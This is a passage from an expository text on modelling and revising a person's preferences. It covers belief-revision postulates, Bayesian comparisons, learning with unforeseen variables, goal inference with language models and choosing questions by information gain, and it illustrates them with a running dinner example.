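- Someone at a market believes that the goods are never worth what the hawkers ask. This person can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, with a 50 per cent chance of being talked into buying.

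In both cases, the person can act on a present preference or risk having a different one later. The trees have the same shape and rewards, so a method that uses only the tree must give the same advice in both. Yet it seems sensible to sleep on the holiday decision and to ignore the hawkers.

Cadilhac and colleagues separate the cases by adding a preference about what kind of person to be:

| Preference | Holiday | Market |
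|---|---|---|
| Character | Reasonable over impulsive | Reasonable over impulsive |
| Purchase | Buying over not buying | Not buying over buying |
| What to do now | If reasonable and wanting to buy, wait | If reasonable and not wanting to buy, don't listen |

If the holidaymaker wakes up no longer wanting to go, the observer revises the purchase preference in the usual way. The preference for waiting stays in the net but no longer applies.

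This gives the intuitive answers, but only because the modeller has supplied the preference against impulsiveness and its link to waiting or listening. A defender of decision trees could reply that "a holiday booked on impulse" is a different outcome from "a holiday booked after reflection" and give it a lower reward. Spohn's cases are therefore stronger evidence that a model needs preferences about one's own character than that it needs to be a CP-net. They also matter for inference, because someone who puts off a purchase may want it very much, and an observer who takes the delay for lack of interest would record the wrong preference.

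### Ranking the comparisons themselves

After the pasta dinner, the observer erased both of Ana's old entries because the observer had no reason to keep one over the other. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) provides a reason by ranking the comparisons themselves. It builds on the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that preferences over preferences can settle conflicts among the preferences being ranked.

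Suppose the record ranks fish, soup, pasta and bread in that order, and Ana now prefers pasta to fish. If the observer is most confident about fish over soup, the method works like this:

1. Start with pasta over fish and add every old comparison that isn't part of a cycle with it. Bread therefore stays below the other three dishes.
2. Try the most secure of the remaining direct comparisons, fish over soup. It creates no cycle, so keep it.
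3. Try the next one, soup over pasta. It would complete a cycle, so leave it out.

The new ranking is pasta, fish, soup, bread. If soup over pasta had been more secure, the ranking would have been soup, pasta, fish, bread. If the two comparisons were equally secure, the observer would drop both, as in the procedure for CP-nets. Haret and Wallner don't say where the ranking of comparisons should come from. An observer could rank them by the number of meals that support each one.

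Four axioms describe this way of choosing. In them, o, o₁ and o₂ are pieces of new preference information:

- P1: The result contains o, some direct comparisons from the old ranking and whatever follows from these, without cycles.
- P2: The result keeps every comparison that is not part of a cycle with o.
- P3: Revising by o₁ and o₂ together gives nothing beyond what the observer would get by revising by o₁ and then adding o₂.
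- P4: It also gives nothing less, provided that adding o₂ creates no cycle.

P3 and P4 make the choices coherent. An observer who treats fish over soup as more secure than soup over pasta in one revision can't reverse that order in the next. Haret and Wallner prove that a method satisfies the axioms exactly when it acts as if it followed a fixed ranking of comparisons.

The theorem needs a restriction called coordination: any earlier comparisons that are consistent with o₁ must remain consistent after the observer adds o₂, unless o₂ settles them directly. Suppose the observer's earlier comparisons are, from most to least confident, fish over soup, soup over pasta, and pasta over bread. If Ana now prefers bread to fish, the observer has to drop only pasta over bread. If she also prefers pasta to fish, the observer has to drop soup over pasta instead, and can then keep pasta over bread even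 though it is the weakest of the three.

Haret and Wallner's later paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, shows that even keeping what the best candidates share can waste information. In its example, a streaming service ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy, but the user then says that the comedy is better than the arthouse film. The two closest rankings that fit this statement are comedy > arthouse > biopic and biopic > comedy > arthouse. They share only "comedy over arthouse", which also allows comedy > biopic > arthouse, a ranking that reverses every old preference. An observer who stores both of the closest rankings can exclude that one, and can decide between the two as soon as the user chooses between the biopic and either of the other films. A service that has to display a single list before then needs some way to break the tie.

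P1 draws only on direct comparisons, and an example from Grüne-Yanoff shows why this matters. Suppose the notes contain fish over soup and soup over pasta, and Ana then shows that she prefers pasta to soup and, later, soup to fish. An observer who stored only direct comparisons can replace them one at a time and end with the ranking pasta, soup, fish. An observer who had also stored "fish over pasta" would face a conflict at the second change, caused by an entry that none of Ana's choices supported.

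### What a mistaken choice can do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most controversial AGM postulate for revision is that new information is always accepted. Some claims are so implausible that a person may reasonably refuse to believe them. An observer of behaviour has a more ordinary reason to be cautious, because people sometimes do things by mistake.

Suppose Ana prefers fish to soup but chooses it only 73 per cent of the time. If the observer revises the record after every dinner to match her latest choice, the record will be right 73 per cent of the time, however many dinners the observer sees. An observer using a Bayesian model that allows for slips would become almost certain, after enough dinners, that she prefers fish.

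Mistaken choices that create longer cycles do more lasting damage. If Ana takes pasta over fish by mistake, the CP-net procedure removes two recorded preferences, fish over soup and soup over pasta. When she takes fish over pasta the next day, the observer corrects that comparison but doesn't restore the two removed entries.

Under AGM theory's Recovery postulate, an agent that removes a belief and then restores it should also regain everything lost with it. This postulate is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader of a book about Cleopatra believes that she had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had children. If a reliable source later reports that she had a child, the reader shouldn't go back to believing in both the son and the daughter, because that belief came from the novel. Ana's lost entries came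 from dinners that really happened, so the observer wants them back. It can rebuild them if it has kept the original record of menus and choices.

Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, study how well revision finds the truth. Their observer ranks whole hypotheses by plausibility, and they compare three ways to respond to new evidence:

- minimal revision moves only the most plausible hypotheses that fit the evidence to the top;
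- lexicographic revision moves all the hypotheses that fit above all those that don't;
- conditioning deletes the hypotheses that don't fit.

Minimal revision can always find the truth from a suitable starting order if there are finitely many hypotheses, the observer can see evidence both for and against each claim, and no evidence is wrong. This guarantee fails when some evidence is wrong, even if later evidence corrects every error.

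Suppose Ana prefers fish to soup and curry to pasta, and the observer starts with all four combinations of these two preferences equally plausible. She mistakenly chooses pasta over curry, then soup over fish. She then chooses fish over soup once, and after that the observer only sees her choose curry over pasta. Under minimal revision, the single fish choice promotes only the hypothesis that she prefers fish and pasta. When she starts choosing curry, "fish and curry" and "soup and curry" tie for most plausible and remain tied, even though the observer has seen her correct her soup choice. Lexicographic revision ranks "fish and curry" first. Conditioning does worst because it eliminates the true hypothesis after her first mistake. One more choice of fish over soup would break the tie under minimal revision, but the observer may never see one.

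An observer can reduce these problems by waiting for a pattern before it revises, but it will then react more slowly when Ana's preferences really change. Waiting doesn't help the observer account for how strong a preference is, since it records a mild preference for fish and a strong one as the same entry and revises both just as easily.

The amount of computation can also grow quickly. Suppose the notes rank fish above each of 20 other dishes and each of those above pasta, but don't rank the 20 against one another. If Ana takes pasta over fish, the observer must reverse one of two entries for every dish, which gives 2²⁰, or more than a million, equally small sets of changes. No old entry survives in all the resulting records, so keeping only what they share would erase all 40 entries after a single dinner. Cadilhac and colleagues note that checking a record for consistency is fast, but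 the number of possible revisions can grow exponentially in the worst case. Haret and Wallner's method goes through the comparisons once, in order of security, but it needs a complete ranking to start with.

### When to revise and when to use Bayes's rule

Revision has a clear advantage in Ana's case because the observer doesn't need to think of her ranking in advance. After five soup dinners, the Bayesian observer in the previous section was nearly certain that pasta was her favourite, because none of its utility functions ranked soup first. An observer who revises the original notes concludes that she prefers soup to both fish and pasta, and leaves those two unranked, which better describes what she has done.

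The two approaches can also agree. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) considers an agent who learns that an event has happened. If she keeps her earlier preferences conditional on that event and her preferences among certain outcomes, minimal change produces the same new preferences as Bayes's rule. For example, someone who would rather have an umbrella than sunglasses if it rains will prefer the umbrella under either method once it starts raining. The methods can give different results if she instead protects some of her unconditional preferences. *Bayesian update rules and minimal change preference revision* (2026) finds that they can also differ when the agent starts with imprecise probabilities, because Bayesian conditioning can remove preferences that a minimal change would keep.

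The choice between Bayes's rule and the rule that new information overrides old depends mainly on where the evidence comes from. *Belief Revision*, a critique of the field, argues that researchers should describe the situation their postulates are meant for. The overriding rule, for example, suits an explicit correction. In a recorded conversation that Cadilhac and colleagues quote, one speaker suggests meeting on a Thursday, then notices a mistake about the time and says that they can't meet that day. The listener should replace the old preference. Bayes's rule is better for repeated choices that may include slips, because it weighs the new evidence against the old.

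An observer can also keep both a stored ranking and a probability for each comparison that Ana faces, and revise the ranking only when the evidence for a reversal is strong. For example, when the odds that she prefers soup to fish reach 20 to 1, the observer can change that entry and use the remaining probabilities to decide which other entries to keep.

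## Choosing which unmodelled options and factors to add

Revision reorders the dishes already in the notes. But suppose Ana takes soup whenever the turmeric jar is on the counter and fish whenever it is away. No single ranking of fish, soup and pasta fits that pattern, so the observer has to add something to its model. The kitchen also contains a radio, a calendar and dozens of other jars. If the observer allowed for 40 such factors, each present or absent, it would have to distinguish 2⁴⁰ situations, about a trillion, and it has watched Ana eat only seven meals. It therefore needs a way to choose what to add.

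### Rules for adding to a model

Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, describe a program that learns to make good decisions although it starts out unaware of most of what matters. Besides keeping its model consistent, the program follows these principles:

- Satisfaction: the model must allow for everything that the evidence shows to be possible, however rarely it happens.
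- Minimality: the model should distinguish two situations, or link two factors, only if the evidence justifies it.
- Conservativity: new evidence should change the set of hypotheses as little as possible.

Satisfaction is a strict requirement, while Minimality and Conservativity are defaults that evidence can override. An ordinary Bayesian learner doesn't need Satisfaction, because its initial hypotheses already cover everything it will ever see. Minimality is necessary because adding an irrelevant variable never makes an acceptable model unacceptable, so a learner without Minimality could keep adding variables indefinitely. Conservativity applies the principle of minimal change from belief revision to the list of possibilities.

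Seeing an option once can be enough to add it to the model. If Ana eats curry once, curry belongs in the model even if she never eats it again. Adding turmeric as an influence on her choices takes more evidence, because we can see a jar of turmeric on the counter, but its effect on her dinner is a hypothesis.

### A farmer who has never heard of fungus

Innes and colleagues' main example is a farmer who plants barley every year. The farmer chooses a grain and a fertiliser based on the soil type and rainfall, and cares about the crop's yield and protein content. One year the usual choices produce deformed plants. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it.

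The farmer now has to add an outcome (fungus) and an action (applying fungicide), work out how they relate to everything else, and rate a harvest lower if it has fungus. Planting more barley would probably never have led the farmer to the idea of fungicide.

In the program, a fully informed expert takes the neighbour's part. The program can discover a new variable in several ways:

| What happens | What the program does | What it might learn about |
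|---|---|---|
| The expert recommends an unfamiliar action | Adds the action | Pesticide |
| Two harvests match on everything the farmer is thought to care about, but their rewards differ | Asks what else the farmer cares about | Bad publicity |
| The expert prefers one action on one occasion and the opposite on another, in circumstances that look the same | Asks what was different beforehand | Temperature |
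| The program finds no plausible effect for one of its variables | Asks what that variable affects | Weeds |

The program could guess the missing factor instead of asking the expert, but it would then need a way to withdraw wrong guesses, which would complicate every later update. The expert names at most one new variable in each message. This keeps the calculation manageable, since the number of ways to connect variables grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

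It also means that some advice is incomplete. The expert may say that pesticide without fertiliser would have been better in the present circumstances. That could be true only because insects are plentiful this year and local people don't object to pesticides, two factors the farmer hasn't considered. The farmer will at first apply the advice to every year with the same soil and rainfall. If the expert later gives the opposite advice in what looks like the same situation, the farmer can infer that they have overlooked some factor.

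Once a new variable Z has entered the model, the program has to consider whether it affects each of the others. Let S be a set of variables that might jointly determine some outcome. The program divides the old probability of S between a version without Z and a version with it:

new P(S) ∝ (1 − ρ) × old P(S)

new P(S and Z) ∝ ρ × old P(S)

Here ρ is a small number, 0.1 in the main experiments. Suppose the farmer has three hypotheses about what determines yield and then learns about temperature:

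| Hypothesis about yield | Before | After, without temperature | After, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Grain and fertiliser | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Fertiliser | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Grain alone is still twice as likely as grain and fertiliser together. The program can't measure how hot the earlier summers were, so it discards its old counts but keeps the probabilities it derived from them. It gives these probabilities the weight of 20 observations, so that a moderate amount of new evidence can overturn them.

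### How well the program learned

Innes and colleagues tested the program on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and therefore more than two million possible states. The program began with two of these variables, one action and one outcome. It then received 3,000 pieces of evidence from its own trials and the expert's messages. The researchers ran each test 100 times.

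They measured how much expected reward the final policy lost compared with the best one, where rewards ranged from 0 to 50. These are the average losses on the problems where the full method did best and worst:

| Version of the program | Loss on its best problem | Loss on its worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Forgets old probabilities when it adds a variable | 0.78 | 1.44 |
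| Has no preference for simple models | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Each principle therefore helped. Without Minimality, the program ran out of time or memory in 70 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the problem. The program made the best decisions when it had every variable from the start, but these often took three to eight times as long to compute. A program that discovers variables one at a time usually has enough evidence, by the time it discovers each one, to rule out most of the possible connections.

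The better final policy brought little extra reward during learning. On its best problem, the full method collected 0.7 per cent more in total than the version that never added a variable. One reason is that each message from the expert replaced a trial. An expert who interrupted at almost every mistake sent up to 15 times as many messages, and the total reward fell by about 30 per cent.

The program also reached a nearly optimal policy for the barley farm. In one run it did so without discovering weeds or infestation. It linked the number of insects directly to the yield instead of through infestation. A missing factor can do little harm if the model already contains its causes and effects.

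*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the method to sequences of decisions, where keeping old information again made learning faster. In both papers the expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake, which would not be true of any neighbour.

### From one's own harvests to someone else's dinners

The barley program models its own decision problem and records its reward after every harvest. An observer of Ana, by contrast, sees which dish she takes but not how much she enjoys it.

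Because of this difference, the observer can't rely on the program's clearest sign that something is missing. The program assumes that identical outcomes always bring identical rewards, so if two harvests look the same but differ in reward, its model must lack a variable. Ana sometimes takes the dish she likes less, so she may choose differently from the same menu even when the observer's model lacks nothing, and the observer has to compare probabilities instead.

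The same principles apply. The observer should include in its model any dish Ana has eaten, should not link the radio to her dinner without a reason, and should keep what it has learned about pasta when it adds turmeric.

An observer also has to distinguish their own ignorance from the agent's. If Ana had cooked with turmeric for years but the observer's notes had no column for it, the observer can reinterpret all her earlier meals. If she first tasted it last week, it can't explain anything she did before that. Cadilhac and colleagues argue that people can't want something they have no idea of, so they form preferences about a new thing only when they discover it.

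### What turmeric does to the old preferences

The diner in the story told by Cadilhac and colleagues prefers fish to soup and coffee to tea. The effect of a discovery on these preferences depends on which way the arrows run in her CP-net:

| Discovery | New preferences | Effect on the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Chocolate over no chocolate, whatever the meal | None |
| Wine | White with fish, red with soup | None |
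| Turmeric | Turmeric over no turmeric, and soup over fish when there is turmeric | "Fish over soup" now applies only without turmeric |

Her preference about wine depends on the meal, so the observer adds a table for wine and leaves the table for meals unchanged. But her preference about meals depends on turmeric, so adding turmeric requires an arrow from it to the meal and a second row in the table for meals.

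The evidence concerns only meals with turmeric, so the observer changes only that row. If the observer also recorded a preference for soup without turmeric, the two rows would be equivalent to a single entry, "soup over fish", that doesn't depend on turmeric. Under minimal change, the observer therefore keeps "fish over soup" for days without turmeric. If the model allows indifference, the observer can conclude only that, without turmeric, she either still prefers fish or is indifferent.

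The new variable has to mean that turmeric is available, not that it is in the dish, because the net ranks turmeric above no turmeric in all circumstances. If the variable described the dish, the net would rank fish with turmeric above plain fish, although the diner thinks turmeric and fish don't go together.

Keeping the old entry for days without turmeric also assumes that the entry came from a meal when the jar was away. This is true of Ana's "fish over soup", so the entry is in the right row. If the jar had been out at that meal, the observer would have no direct evidence about days without it.

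### The odds for turmeric

The CP-net is built on the assumption that turmeric matters to the diner, but an observer of Ana has to work out whether it matters to her. Under hypothesis U3, she values fish at 0, soup at 1 and pasta at 2, and the jar is irrelevant. The alternative combines the values in U1 (fish 2, soup 1, pasta 0) with a rule that the jar raises the value of soup by 2. Since the alternative needs an extra factor, the observer gives it only a hundredth of U3's prior probability.

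Ana's seven meals have a probability of 0.11 under the turmeric hypothesis and 0.015 under U3, a ratio of about 7.4. Multiplying by the prior odds of 0.01 gives odds of 0.07, so U3 is still far ahead. If the observer then puts the jar away for three days and Ana takes fish each time, the odds against U3 rise 20-fold:

| Evidence so far | Odds of turmeric against U3 | Odds of turmeric against U1 |
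|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All seven meals | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Three more days without the jar, fish each time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column matters because U1 without any turmeric also predicts fish on the three new days, though it explains the five soup dinners poorly. After all ten meals, the turmeric hypothesis is the most probable of the four, but only at 0.42, with U1 and U3 at 0.29 each. Two more soup dinners with the jar and two more fish dinners without it would raise that probability to 0.85. Either kind of dinner alone would leave one of the rivals plausible.

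The prior of a hundredth expresses Minimality as a number, and the result depends on it. If the observer would have blamed any of a thousand things in the kitchen just as readily, a prior of a thousandth would be more appropriate, and Ana would have to take fish on five days without the jar before the odds against U3 passed 1. The observer also has to choose the size of the effect. The probability of five soup dinners in a row is 0.03 if turmeric adds 1 to the value of soup, 0.21 if it adds 2 and 0.78 if it adds 4. A careful observer would spread its prior over several sizes.

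The calculation relies on photographs that show where the jar was. If there were no photographs, and the observer thought the jar equally likely to have been out or away at each meal, the turmeric hypothesis would give the seven meals a probability of 0.013, slightly less than U3 does. Most of the turmeric hypothesis's advantage therefore comes from the match between the jar and the soup.

Anything else present on the same five days, such as a new lamp, explains those dinners equally well. Moving only the jar distinguishes the effect of the turmeric from that of the lamp.

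### Keeping the old odds

In both the barley program and the calculation for Ana, adding a new hypothesis lowers the probabilities of the old ones without changing the ratios among them. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a general principle in 2013 under the name reverse Bayesianism. Bayes's rule also preserves the ratios among the existing possibilities that remain, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them.

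A medical example from Innes and Lascarides shows the appeal of the idea. A doctor prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The doctor has to take the trait into account, but may already know a lot about how age and dose change the drug's effects, and shouldn't have to relearn it.

The principle runs into difficulty when the new possibility changes how to interpret old evidence. After the first seven meals, the probability of U3 was 0.95 and that of U1 was 0.05. Adding the turmeric hypothesis lowers these to 0.89 and 0.04, and gives the new hypothesis 0.07. The ratio of U3 to U1 is still 20 to 1, as the principle requires.

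But the observer may care more about the simpler question of whether Ana prefers soup to fish when there is no turmeric. The odds that she does were 20 to 1 and are now only 8 to 1, because the turmeric hypothesis matches U1 on such days. The observer had considered both answers from the start, yet the ratio between their probabilities has changed. It should have, because the five soup dinners were the main evidence that she prefers soup, and turmeric could also explain them. The principle's advice therefore depends on how finely the observer describes the old possibilities.

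It also doesn't determine how much probability a new hypothesis should receive. In Ana's case, the observer chose one hundredth by judgment. An observer could reserve some probability in advance for "something I haven't thought of", but that hypothesis makes no predictions about dinner, so Bayes's rule can't raise or lower its probability unless the observer invents a likelihood for it.

### Where candidates come from

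All of this assumes that somebody has thought of turmeric. In the barley example, the expert supplies the idea. An observer without an expert can generate candidates from the agent's past actions, then discard those that don't make sense.

The model of open-ended goal inference developed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues works this way. They designed it for Block Words, the word-guessing game with lettered blocks. After every move, the program does the following:

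1. It proposes a few new words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics about which letters tend to follow one another.
2. It plans how a sensible builder would spell each word and calculates how probable the observed moves are under that plan.
3. It weights each new word by its prior probability times the probability of the moves, divided by the probability of proposing that word. The division stops a word from gaining weight merely because it comes easily to mind.
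4. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses according to the latest move.
5. It draws a small number of guesses in proportion to their weights, and drops the rest.

Earlier versions of inverse plan search needed a fixed list of goals. Here the list changes as the builder works, and the program never has to plan for every word in the dictionary.

The researchers ran 16 scenarios with 100 participants, each of whom saw eight. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. The researchers designed the scenarios to separate their model's predictions from those of exact inference and of word completion alone. Some scenarios were straightforward, some made an obvious completion irrational, some began with misleading moves, and some had uncommon words as goals.

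To compare two sets of guesses, the researchers added up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one observer is sure of "pink" and another is torn between "pink" and "link", the score is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. These were the average scores against the participants' guesses:

| Method | Similarity to people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposing and filtering | 0.33–0.36 |
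| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposing only | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people | 0.44 |

The methods differ little in how closely they match people, and all of them match people much less closely than one group of people matches another. The pattern of errors is more persuasive evidence that the filtering program resembles people. When the opening moves were misleading, both the participants and the program stayed with "atom" and "custom" for too long, a mistake that exact inference should avoid. The program resembled people most when it kept only two guesses at a time.

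Two features of the experiment may have favoured this result. For a correct word, participants earned ten cents divided by the number of words on their list, which rewarded short lists. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the responses, mostly from people who added guesses but never removed any, so the remaining participants may filter more carefully than people usually do.

The quality of the proposals matters a great deal. One crude proposal method completed a randomly chosen stack instead of the latest one. Without filtering, it gave the true word an average probability of about 0.07. Filtering raised this to between 0.12 and 0.16, but better proposals gave a higher probability with the same filter.

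An observer in Ana's kitchen could use the same approach to find missing dishes. If she puts a pan of water on the stove, soup and pasta are natural guesses. If she then lowers a piece of fish into the water, both become unlikely, and the observer might propose poached fish, which isn't in the notes. But it can do so only if it has the concept of poaching. Block Words had too many possible goals to list conveniently, but they were all in the program's dictionary, so none was unknown in the way that fungus was unknown to the farmer.

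### Goals proposed in conversation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested language models as a more general source of proposals, since these models encode a great deal of information about what people do and why. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) use them this way in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*.

An open-universe assistance game extends the assistance game, a formal model in which a machine helps a person whose goal only the person knows. That goal is normally fixed and comes from a known set. In the open-universe version, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and the reward is the number of current goals that the machine satisfies. For example, a shopper might first ask for cake ingredients, then mention that the cake is vanilla and for 12 people, and add "no dairy" only after a question.

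Exact inference is infeasible here, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a system called GOOD. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some the person has only implied, removes those that are finished or no longer plausible, and ranks the rest.

In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs. The more likely set in each pair gets two winning points, and the other gets two losing points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one winning point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. A set's score is its winning points divided by its total points. For example, a set with two wins, one loss and one tie with an equally likely set has five winning points and two losing points, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. The system acts on sets with high scores and low variance, and may ask about the others.

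This variance shrinks as the language model makes more comparisons, even if the person has said nothing new. It therefore measures how consistently the model ranks a set of goals, not how accurately the ranking reflects the person's preferences.

A separate test of ranking used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise method always found it, while asking a model directly for the best candidate or for probabilities succeeded 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the models had to generate the candidates themselves, the pairwise method fell to 33 per cent, no better than the alternatives, which scored between 27 and 37. These were small models, and stronger ones should propose better candidates, but ranking can still find the right answer only if it is among them.

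Ma and colleagues also tested the whole system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In all three, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that used the full conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more per round. The gaps were larger for the robot and programming, where fewer outcomes would satisfy the user.

Language models played the users and also graded most of the results. In small checks on two of the areas, their grades for the systems' actions correlated with human judges' grades at 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the scoring favored it by penalizing any system that didn't display a list of goals.

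### How long to keep looking

Searching for missing options takes time that the observer could use on the ones it knows. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, calculate when such a search can succeed. They add an "explore" action to a Markov decision process. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that the agent didn't know it had.

The answer depends on D(1, t), the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds if exactly one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each attempt, because there are fewer places left. Someone looking for a proof may become less hopeful as the failures mount up. The table shows the probability of having found the missing action after a given number of attempts:

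| Chance of success on attempt t | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% |

In the last row, the chance never reaches one half, however long the search continues. This is true even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

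Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act almost optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum converges and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there are problems where no method can guarantee this. The speed of learning depends on how fast the sum grows. Growth like log T over T attempts is enough for learning in polynomial time, while growth like log log T can require exponential time.

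Their algorithm also has the agent stop exploring in a state if it has found nothing new by the time the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the assumed number of states and δ the acceptable risk of failure. With one state, a 5 per cent risk and a constant 1 in 100 chance of success, that takes 439 attempts.

An observer does better to test every jar visible in the photographs than to try to imagine anything that might influence Ana, because the jars are finite in number and testing them all will eventually reach the turmeric. The open-ended search offers no such assurance. The theory's weak point is that the agent must know D in advance, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the chance of discovering something they have never conceived of. Halpern and colleagues treat this chance as the agent's subjective estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the agent may give up too early or search too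 long.

### A starting value for something new

Once the observer has added curry, it needs an initial estimate of curry's value. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that when a learner reaches a state it didn't know existed, it should give that state the average estimated value of the states it already knows. If fish is worth 3 to Ana, soup 2 and pasta 1, curry would start at 2.

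To encourage exploration, the learner first assigns every known state the highest possible value, then lowers these estimates as it gains experience. The method works only if no estimate falls below the true value, since the learner might otherwise neglect a good state. A state discovered early starts at the average of very optimistic estimates, while one discovered late starts closer to the true value of a typical state.

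Zhu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the learner's total loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Their bound is comparable to the best bounds for learners that know all the states from the start.

The proof requires a "homeland" condition: with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. Soup with turmeric violates this condition because the diner likes it better than anything she knew before. So an observer can't rely on the proof's guarantee if the reason for looking for missing options is that the agent seems to want something better.

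The barley program uses less optimistic starting values. It gives a reward of 0, the lowest possible in the random problems, to any outcome about which it has no evidence. If the expert has implied that an outcome is better than some known reward, the program sets that outcome's reward 0.1 above the known one. It still tries unfamiliar things despite these low starting values because it chooses a random action 30 per cent of the time.

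Either rule suits a learner that will soon try the new option itself. An observer of Ana may wait months for her to eat curry, and in the meantime a value of 2 looks the same as a finding that she likes curry as much as soup. The observer should mark the value as a placeholder and leave curry unranked.

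## Asking the agent when its actions are not enough

An observer who only watches Ana may wait months for a menu that offers both curry and fish, but the observer could ask her today which she would rather have. Some comparisons never come up. In the corridor, for example, Ana's walks could not show whether she likes room C, but she could tell the observer.

The agent's answer to a question is also behaviour, so the observer needs a choice model for answers too. She may answer without thinking, or praise a dish to be polite. Questions also take her time, so the observer should ask the most useful ones first.

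### Choosing a question

The usual measure of usefulness is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the observer's uncertainty. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summing over the hypotheses

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. For each question, the observer calculates the entropy that would remain after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the average from the current entropy.

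After ten meals, three hypotheses about Ana were still plausible: that she prefers fish to soup unless the turmeric jar is out (probability 0.42), U1, which ranks fish, soup and pasta in that order (0.29), and U3, which reverses it (0.29). If she answers without mistakes, the questions compare as follows:

| Question | Turmeric hypothesis | U1 | U3 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does turmeric affect which dinner you want? | Yes | No | No | 0.98 bits |
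| Fish or soup, with the jar out? | Soup | Fish | Soup | 0.87 bits |
| Fish or soup, with the jar away? | Fish | Fish | Soup | 0.87 bits |

The turmeric question comes first because it divides the probability most evenly.

If Ana makes mistakes as often when answering as she does at dinner (β = 1), "fish or soup" provides only 0.13 bits. "Fish or pasta", with the jar away, separates the same hypotheses but provides 0.40 bits, because those dishes differ more in value and she is less likely to pick the wrong one. Information gain therefore favours questions that people find easy to answer. According to *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), information gain is the standard rule in preference learning. Bıyık and colleagues found in 2020 that it beat an older rule, volume removal, on learning speed and ease of answering.

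The observer may not need to know everything about Ana. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare pairs of patient outcomes, and chooses each question for what it should reveal about the one quantity being estimated. Suppose the observer has to serve Ana fish or soup tomorrow with the jar away. Under the first two hypotheses fish is worth 2 to her and soup 1, and under U3 fish is worth 0 and soup 1. Serving fish has an expected value of 0.71 × 2 = 1.42. The turmeric question is the best one for learning about Ana, but it can't improve on this value, because fish would be at least as good as soup after either answer. Asking "fish or soup, with the jar away?" would raise the expected value to 1.71 if she answers correctly.

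### Asking about what a person neglected to teach

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses information gain to choose questions for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations. Someone showing the arm how to carry a cup of coffee might keep it upright and away from a laptop, but forget about the person sitting nearby. The robot can then become confident of something false about the neglected feature and waste its first questions correcting the error.

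Their robot first sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, treats the weights of the neglected ones as unknown, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it shows people pairs of movements that differ in those features.

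In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four features that mattered. Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward by the true value of the 20 test movements with the highest learned reward. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the new method beat standard active learning by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions for one combination. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

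Twelve people then answered ten questions about each of two coffee-carrying tasks, under four versions of the system. Here the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected. Correcting the robot's starting beliefs improved the learned reward, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on (p < 0.001 for each). Doing both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Telling participants the feature also made the questions easier to answer, although they didn't significantly prefer the versions that did this.

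Focusing on one feature has a drawback. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, the robot that gave explanations improved quickly and then got worse. The answers it received about distance from the person did not help it learn how to weigh that distance against the laptop. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

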